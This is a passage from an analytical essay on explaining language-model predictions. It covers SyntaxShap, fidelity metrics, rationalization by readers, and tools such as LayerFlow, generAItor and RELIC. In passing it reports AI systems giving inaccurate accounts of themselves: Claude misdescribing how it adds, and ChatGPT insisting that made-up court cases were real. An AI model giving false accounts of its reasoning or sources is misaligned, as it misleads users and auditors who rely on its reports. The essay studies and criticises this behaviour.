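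SyntaxShap uses only subsets that follow the grammar of the sentence. A program called a parser first arranges the words in a dependency tree, usually with the main verb at the top, the words that depend on it one level down, and so on. A coalition may include some or all of the words at one level, but only together with every word from the levels above, and with none from below. The score of word i is then

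φ_i = (1/N_i) Σ [f(S ∪ {x_i}) − f(S)],

where f is the probability of the predicted word, the sum runs over the allowed coalitions S that don't contain the word x_i, and N_i is the number of those coalitions.

In "The critic hated the film", the verb "hated" is at the top of the syntax tree, "critic" and "film" are on the second level, and the two articles are on the third. An ordinary Shapley value for "film" would use all 16 subsets of the other four words. SyntaxShap uses only three: no words, "hated" alone, and "hated" with "critic". A weighted version also divides each word's score by its level in the tree, on the assumption that words near the top matter more.

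An explanation designed this way could lead readers into the rationalization trap that two of its three designers had described. The tree comes from the parser, not the language model, so the scores will reflect human grammar to some extent even if the model doesn't use it. A heatmap that follows grammar will also look sensible to anyone who knows the language.

Amara and colleagues' answer is to test the scores against the model. Their fidelity measure keeps only the highest-scoring t% of the words in each sentence, hides the rest and records how far the probability of the original prediction falls:

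Fid(t) = (1/N) Σ [f(x_i) − f(x̃_i)],

where x_i is now a whole sentence, x̃_i is the same sentence with the low-scoring words hidden, and N is the number of sentences. A small fall means that the method found the words that the prediction depended on. A related measure, divergence, adds up these differences over the model's ten likeliest next words. No reader's opinion enters into either of them, which is what Jacovi and Goldberg had asked for.

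SyntaxShap's results were mixed. On a set of short sentences with and without negation, it had a divergence of 0.499 for the model Mistral 7B, and its weighted version had 0.449. Lower is better. The four rival methods scored between 0.577 and 0.684, but they were weak competition, as all four did slightly worse than random scores, which got 0.574. For the older and smaller GPT-2, removing one word at a time did best, with 0.239 against 0.273 for SyntaxShap and 0.259 for the weighted version. The gap was wider on longer sentences.

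The fidelity test can detect when building in human grammar makes an explanation worse, as it did with GPT-2, but it can't show that Mistral uses grammar the way people do. Keeping the main verb and the words attached to it may preserve a prediction only because the remaining words still resemble a sentence.

Amara and colleagues then looked at 22 sentences in which Mistral seemed to ignore a negation, such as continuing "A father is not a" with "father". They expected a faithful explanation to give "not" a low score, but SyntaxShap ranked the negation as the most important word in over 80% of cases. They conclude that faithful explanations don't necessarily match human expectations.

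They didn't ask any readers what they expected, and I'm not sure the result is as strange as they suggest. A high score means that "not" changed the probability of the next word, which can happen without the model treating "not" as a negation. Expecting a low score assumes that a model either uses the word as people do or doesn't use it at all, which is the kind of assumption the 2022 paper warns about. The tree may also have contributed to the high score, since "not" attaches directly to the verb in a sentence like this one, and the weighted version gives more weight to words near the top.

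A heatmap with "not" in the strongest color could therefore show the word's influence accurately and still lead a reader to believe that Mistral had understood the negation.

### The missing measurement

Sevastjanova and El-Assady promised user studies in 2022, but *SyntaxShap* isn't one of them. It cites the earlier warning about "false rationalization" but doesn't test any readers. It leaves to future work the design of evaluations that would show why a word's importance to a model may differ from what people expect.

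To measure rationalization directly, researchers would need to ask people to explain in their own words why a model gave a certain output, then compare those reasons with a mechanism already confirmed by experiment, like the parallel routes that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for addition. They would also need a group who saw no explanation, because people may invent reasons for a model's behavior even without one. Hong and Roth came closest by collecting written reasons, but they compared people's predictions with GPT-4's answers and had no independent account of how GPT-4 produced those answers. None of these experiments shows how often readers rationalize, or whether explanations make them do it more or less.

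## The six recommendations and how they have fared

Sevastjanova and El-Assady close their 2022 paper with six short paragraphs of advice to designers. They tested none of the advice, and much of it draws on their own earlier work.

### Measured fidelity, fuller coverage and familiar language

The first recommendation is to prevent rationalization by meeting the three conditions. A designer would measure how faithful an explanation is, base it on the model's inner workings, cover the properties that matter and use language that readers already know. Sevastjanova and El-Assady advise finding out what readers expect first. They also suggest familiar metaphors, citing a 2018 workshop paper about minions, sheep and fruit that they wrote with four colleagues. They don't show that metaphors leave people with accurate beliefs, and readers can wrongly apply details of a metaphor to the model.

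Measuring fidelity has turned out to be difficult. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024) point out in *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* that the kind of test they used for SyntaxShap can remove so many words that the sentence looks unlike anything in the model's training text. The prediction can then change because the input is odd, not because the missing words mattered. The test can also fail in the other direction. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) write in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a large model may keep predicting a sentiment after every word that expresses one has been removed, because it falls back on what it learned in training.

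An explanation loses coverage when designers simplify it. Amara and colleagues give the example of the unfinished sentence "After dinner they are not". If the software shows only words that score above some cutoff, the reader may see "dinner" and "not" and have to guess how they fit together.

Sevastjanova and El-Assady have since worked on showing readers where a picture is unreliable. Sevastjanova, Gerling and colleagues (2025), in *LayerFlow*, draw BERT's word vectors as points on a series of scatterplots, one for each layer. Squeezing long vectors into two dimensions pushes some points too close together and pulls others apart. Lines on the plots therefore connect each word to its true nearest neighbors, and colors flag points that have landed in the wrong neighborhood. LayerFlow also labels each cluster with a property that its words share, such as "noun", and shows how certain the label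 is:

certainty = (n/N)² × (n/c)²,

where n is the number of words in the cluster that have the property, N is the number in the whole plot that have it, and c is the size of the cluster. If a cluster of 10 words contains 8 of the plot's 10 nouns, the certainty is 0.8² × 0.8², or about 0.41. The team cites the 2022 paper to explain why such labels can only be hints, since BERT may group words by a property that no person would think to list.

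A computational linguist who tried LayerFlow on the word "cell" saw a quality warning over part of the plot. A closer look showed that the plot had separated prison cells, biological cells and political cells quite well, and that the warning came from a clustering algorithm that had grouped them together. So the uncertainty display also needed some interpretation. Three visualization experts also gave feedback on the design, but the team didn't compare people who saw the warnings with people who didn't.

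### Verification questions

The second recommendation is to ask readers from time to time what they have understood, correct them if they are wrong, and perhaps change the type of explanation. Sevastjanova and El-Assady take the idea of these verification questions from a 2019 workshop paper by El-Assady and colleagues.

An invented exchange about the film-review classifier that counts "bad" and ignores "not" shows how this could work. An editor sees a false heatmap of "The film was not bad" with the strongest color on "not", and concludes that the classifier accounted for the negation. The software displays a question about whether the negative score would rise, fall or stay the same if the review were "The film was bad". "Rise," the editor types, "because without 'not' it's a plain insult." The software runs the classifier on the new sentence and shows that the score hasn't changed. "Then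 why is 'not' colored in?" the editor asks. The software removes the heatmap and shows pairs of reviews with their scores, "bad" next to "not bad" and "dull" next to "not dull". The scores in each pair are identical. The next question on the screen is how the classifier would label "The film was not good". "Positive," the editor answers, "since it only counts 'good'." About "hardly good", the editor says that the examples don't show how the classifier would label it, which is correct.

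The question identifies the reader whom the 2022 decision tree leaves out. It works because the software can check the answer by running the classifier. Questions about mechanisms, such as how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers, are harder to mark because researchers must first trace the mechanism.

The evidence for verification questions is indirect because it concerns how people understand a text or an argument, not a model. In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Advait Sarkar cites one experiment in which guiding questions, such as "what do I understand from the text so far?", improved reading comprehension, and another in which people judged logic better when explanations were phrased as questions. A direct test would compare the beliefs of people who answered verification questions with those of people who saw only the explanation.

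### Explanations that adapt step by step

The third recommendation is to build explanations out of small units and choose each next unit according to what the reader has understood so far. The units, called "explainers", come from *explAIner* (2019), a framework by Thilo Spinner, El-Assady and two colleagues. Users work through them to understand a model, diagnose its faults and refine it, while other tools monitor quality and track earlier steps. For the film review, one explainer might score the words, another delete them one at a time, and a third try replacements. Sevastjanova and El-Assady would add "co-adaptive guidance", from a 2021 paper by Fabian Sperrle and colleagues, so the software would respond to a misunderstanding with more detail or a different type of explanation.

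The software needs some sign that the reader has misunderstood. Wrong answers to verification questions are a better sign than dissatisfaction, because software that relies on dissatisfaction will keep changing the explanation until the reader likes it, which favors plausible explanations over faithful ones.

Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, argue that people who explore explanations freely may not learn what they need to, and that the order in which they see explanations affects how they interpret them. This supports giving readers some guidance, but not necessarily adaptive guidance. The 2022 paper doesn't compare an adaptive explanation with a fixed one that has the same content.

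### Contrasts and counterfactuals

The fourth recommendation concerns how researchers test their own hypotheses. To find out whether BERT represents parts of speech, for example, a researcher may train a smaller model, called a probing classifier, to predict them from BERT's vectors. Sevastjanova and El-Assady object that the classifier is usually a black box too, so its results are open to rationalization. They recommend comparing such top-down tests with open-ended exploration and counterfactuals, especially for people with firm ideas about how language models learn.

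Sevastjanova and El-Assady both worked on *generAItor* (Spinner, Kehlbeck and colleagues, 2024), a tool for this kind of exploration. It draws a model's most likely continuations of a sentence as a branching tree and places trees side by side for prompts that differ by a word. When the prompt was about what a new graduate wants to become, GPT-2 predicted "lawyer" for John and "nurse" for Jessica. The contrast comes from running the model twice, so users don't have to trust the model's explanation of its own behavior.

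Four computational linguists tried generAItor. Two explored eagerly, and two needed more guidance. One of them pointed out that the tree is misleading when many next words are about equally likely, because it shows only a few of them. This is the completeness problem that Sevastjanova and El-Assady, who worked on generAItor, had warned about. Six non-experts tried a different mode for writing text. Both studies evaluated whether the tool was usable and useful, but not whether people ended up with more accurate beliefs about the model.

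Xuan and colleagues propose choosing explanations in pairs, so that each prevents a likely misreading of the other. Suppose a model predicts a high risk of heart attack and cholesterol gets the highest feature score. A patient might conclude that lowering cholesterol would be enough to change the prediction. A counterfactual shows that slightly lower blood pressure and more exercise would change it. But someone who saw only the counterfactual might think blood pressure and exercise had mattered most, a mistake lay people made in earlier user studies.

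To choose a pair, they define H(X) as the amount of intelligible information in explanation X, and I(X;Y) as the amount that X and Y share. Adding Y to X then gains

IG(Y, X) = H(Y) − I(X;Y).

The gain should be large, but some overlap has to remain so that readers can connect the two explanations. Xuan and colleagues suggest several ways to estimate H, such as counting features, but give no fixed formula. Their framework isn't specific to language models, and they leave user studies to future work.

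A chatbot user can simply ask the model for its own counterfactual. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested how well this works with seven models from 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. The models predicted whether a person earned over $50,000, whether a house cost over $1.5 million, and whether a patient had heart disease. Each task used two to four features, so the team could collect a model's prediction for every possible combination (1,600 houses, for instance) and see exactly where its answer changed.

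They then asked the model to change each input so that it would have given the other answer. A counterfactual was valid if the model did give the other answer to the new input in a fresh conversation. The team also measured how far valid counterfactuals overshot:

ED = d(z, z′) − d(z, z*),

where z is the original input, z′ is the model's counterfactual, z* is the nearest input that really flips the answer, and d is a distance that runs from 0 to 1.

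The models' counterfactuals were usually valid but uninformative. o3's were valid every time, but to get a house above $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house in the data in 46% of cases. When the team asked for the smallest change that would work, the models made changes that were too small, and average validity on the income task fell from 97% to 36%. Across all models and tasks, they found the smallest change only 14.9% of the time. Rewording the prediction prompt for one model, Llama 3.3 70B, didn't fix most of its failures.

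In a blog post with the same title, Mayne (2025) describes a clinician who prescribes drugs to lower a patient's blood pressure slightly because of a model's incorrect explanation that this would change its prediction. Mayne suspects that training gives models little incentive to learn about their own behavior. The models tested are now old, and Mayne has since co-written *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), which takes a more favorable view of self-explanations as a way to predict behavior. The 2025 results are a reason to check each counterfactual by running the model, as the software did for the editor, but they don't count against counterfactuals in general.

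### Human-like explanations in words

The fifth recommendation is to use AI rationalization, the technique from *Rationalization*, which conflicts with the first recommendation. Sevastjanova and El-Assady consider the technique particularly relevant for people whose mental model of something differs from a language model's representation of it.

Ehsan and colleagues recorded 12 people thinking aloud as they played *Frogger*, an arcade game about crossing a busy road and a river. They used the players' remarks to write a grammar that generates similar sentences, then trained a network to translate an agent's situation and move into one of those sentences. The network receives the agent's real position and move, so it can describe the situation correctly. But the reasons it gives come from how people talk about the game, and the researchers note that learning algorithms don't learn to play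 it as people do. They still expect a rationalization to give some insight into what the agent is doing, even though it need not match how the agent decided.

They then showed 53 people videos of three robots performing the same task identically. One gave rationalizations, one announced its moves ("I will move right"), and one displayed numbers. Participants found the rationalizing robot the most satisfying. One said its remarks let them "get into" its mind, and another said it felt like a friend. Participants were not asked to predict what the robot would do next, so the study shows that they liked the explanations but not whether they understood the robot. Ehsan and colleagues proposed studying how inaccurate rationalizations could become before people lost confidence.

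An explanation like this fails the fidelity condition whenever the agent's real reasons differ from a human player's. It is also least suitable for the readers to whom Sevastjanova and El-Assady recommend it. Those readers picture a model as working like a person, and a human-sounding story confirms that picture when it needs correcting.

The same paragraph of the 2022 paper allows a safer reading. Sevastjanova and El-Assady then suggest adding plain sentences to statistical explanations, to tell readers which features mattered and why. They cite a 2018 workshop paper on "verbalization" that they wrote with six colleagues. For the film review, such a sentence might be "The word 'bad' lowered the score most, and deleting 'not' changed nothing." Both parts of that sentence report measurements. An AI rationalization might instead be "The reviewer sounded unimpressed", which is more natural but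 isn't based on any measurement of the classifier.

If the words only translate measured scores, the conflict with fidelity disappears. But a score for "bad" still doesn't show why the classifier gives the word so much weight. A designer has to measure something else to find the reason, or leave it out. If a language model writes the sentence, it may well supply a reason anyway. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that models can distort faithful scores by overinterpreting them, leaving things out or inventing causes. They recommend tightly constrained prompts, fixed output formats and a step that verifies the text.

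Self-explanations aren't based on measured scores. In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar proposes calling them "exoplanations", because they come from outside the process that produced the answer. In one of his examples, New York lawyers asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had given them were real. It replied that they were and could be found in legal databases, but the cases didn't exist. Sarkar considers it deceptive design to present an exoplanation to someone who expects an explanation. He proposes that when users ask a chatbot to explain its answer, it should display a disclaimer that it can't explain its own behavior, then offer arguments for and against the answer.

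Sarkar thinks a self-explanation cannot, even in theory, reflect the process behind an answer, because the model has no access to information about that process. This is probably too strong. A chatbot that continues a conversation computes each new word partly from internal values it calculated for earlier words, so some trace of the process remains. Experiments are needed to find out whether its explanations use that trace. Claude's false account of how it adds shows only that a model can fail to report its process.

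The practical proposal doesn't depend on the impossibility claim. Palod and colleagues' experiment gives some support to its second half, since people who read arguments on both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers. The disclaimer is more doubtful. Xuan and colleagues argue that warnings about an explanation's limits may not be enough, since designers can't list everything it leaves out and readers may not know what to do with the warning.

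Herrewijnen and colleagues, writing in July 2026, want self-explanations to be "actionable", meaning that they help people make informed decisions and act on them. They suggest that self-explanations could put technical explanations into plain words, support people's decisions and bring different perspectives into a discussion. They call self-explanations "questionably faithful, but potentially highly actionable", yet they also say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one.

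The two claims are compatible only if they apply to different uses. In one of their examples, a language model presents the clinical evidence for and against several diagnoses and a doctor decides. The doctor can check that evidence even if it played no part in the model's processing. But they also propose using self-explanations to audit and debug automated decisions. Faithfulness is essential for that use, because an auditor who reads a false account of why a model refused a loan may correct the wrong fault. Herrewijnen and colleagues report no experiment of their own, but they suggest measuring whether self-explanations improve people's decisions.

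### Learning together

The sixth recommendation is two sentences long. Sevastjanova and El-Assady suggest that several people work with explanations together, to share their mental models of language and learn from each other as well as from the system. They cite no earlier work for it and describe no design.

If a linguist and a programmer disagreed about a high score on "of", they would have a reason to test the model, which neither might have done alone. But people with the same intuitions could just as easily talk each other into the same false belief. Amara and colleagues want linguists, machine learning specialists and end users to help create and evaluate explanations from the start, but that is collaboration among the people who design and test explanations, not among those who read them. To test the sixth recommendation, researchers need to compare groups with people working alone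 and measure what they believe about the model afterwards.

### RELIC and El-Assady's 2026 interview

El-Assady also worked on *RELIC* (Cheng, Sachan and colleagues, 2023), a tool for checking what chatbots write. *RELIC* cites the 2022 paper when warning that fluent text can make people think a model works like a human mind, which could lead to "harmful rationalization". The tool generates several answers to the same question, splits the main answer into separate claims, and uses another language model to check how many of the other answers support each claim. A claim that only a few support is suspect. In tests on biographies with 20 extra answers each, a true claim scored higher than a false one about 86% of the time for InstructGPT and 76% for ChatGPT.

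Ten people used RELIC to check a biography of Don Featherstone, who designed the pink plastic flamingo. They found it easy to use but read the same display differently. Some deleted any claim missing from most of the other answers, while others kept it if nothing contradicted it. One accepted a birth year because, given the dates of Featherstone's career, "it totally makes sense". The study had no comparison group, and Cheng and colleagues warn that a model can be consistently wrong. RELIC also checks facts rather than reasons, so its results can't confirm the 2022 argument about explanations.

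El-Assady described RELIC's method in *Opening the “black box” with explainable AI* (2026), an interview with the Greek journalism organization iMEdD, and named two criteria for explainable AI, faithfulness and comprehensibility. She said machine learning researchers tend to focus on faithfulness and produce explanations that outsiders struggle to follow, while human-centered researchers produce explanations that are easy to follow but may not reflect what the model does. Her lab's approach is "contextual interactive explainability", which lets people ask questions as they work and aims to give them the right content at the right time in the right medium.

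Faithfulness corresponds to the 2022 fidelity condition, apparently in the stricter sense, since she asks that explanations reflect what happens inside the model. Comprehensibility is close to fit but less demanding, because a person can understand an explanation without believing it, as the film critic who invented a grudging tone did with the heatmap. Her recommendation also emphasizes context and audience, which covers some of what the word "comprehensibility" leaves out.

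She did not list completeness as a criterion. She asked whether a user needs to understand a model's internal mechanisms or only needs to know if it is making something up, which suggests that how much an explanation should cover depends on the user's question. That would fit the more modest standard of completeness, but this was a short interview for journalists, so the omission is not evidence that she has abandoned the criterion.
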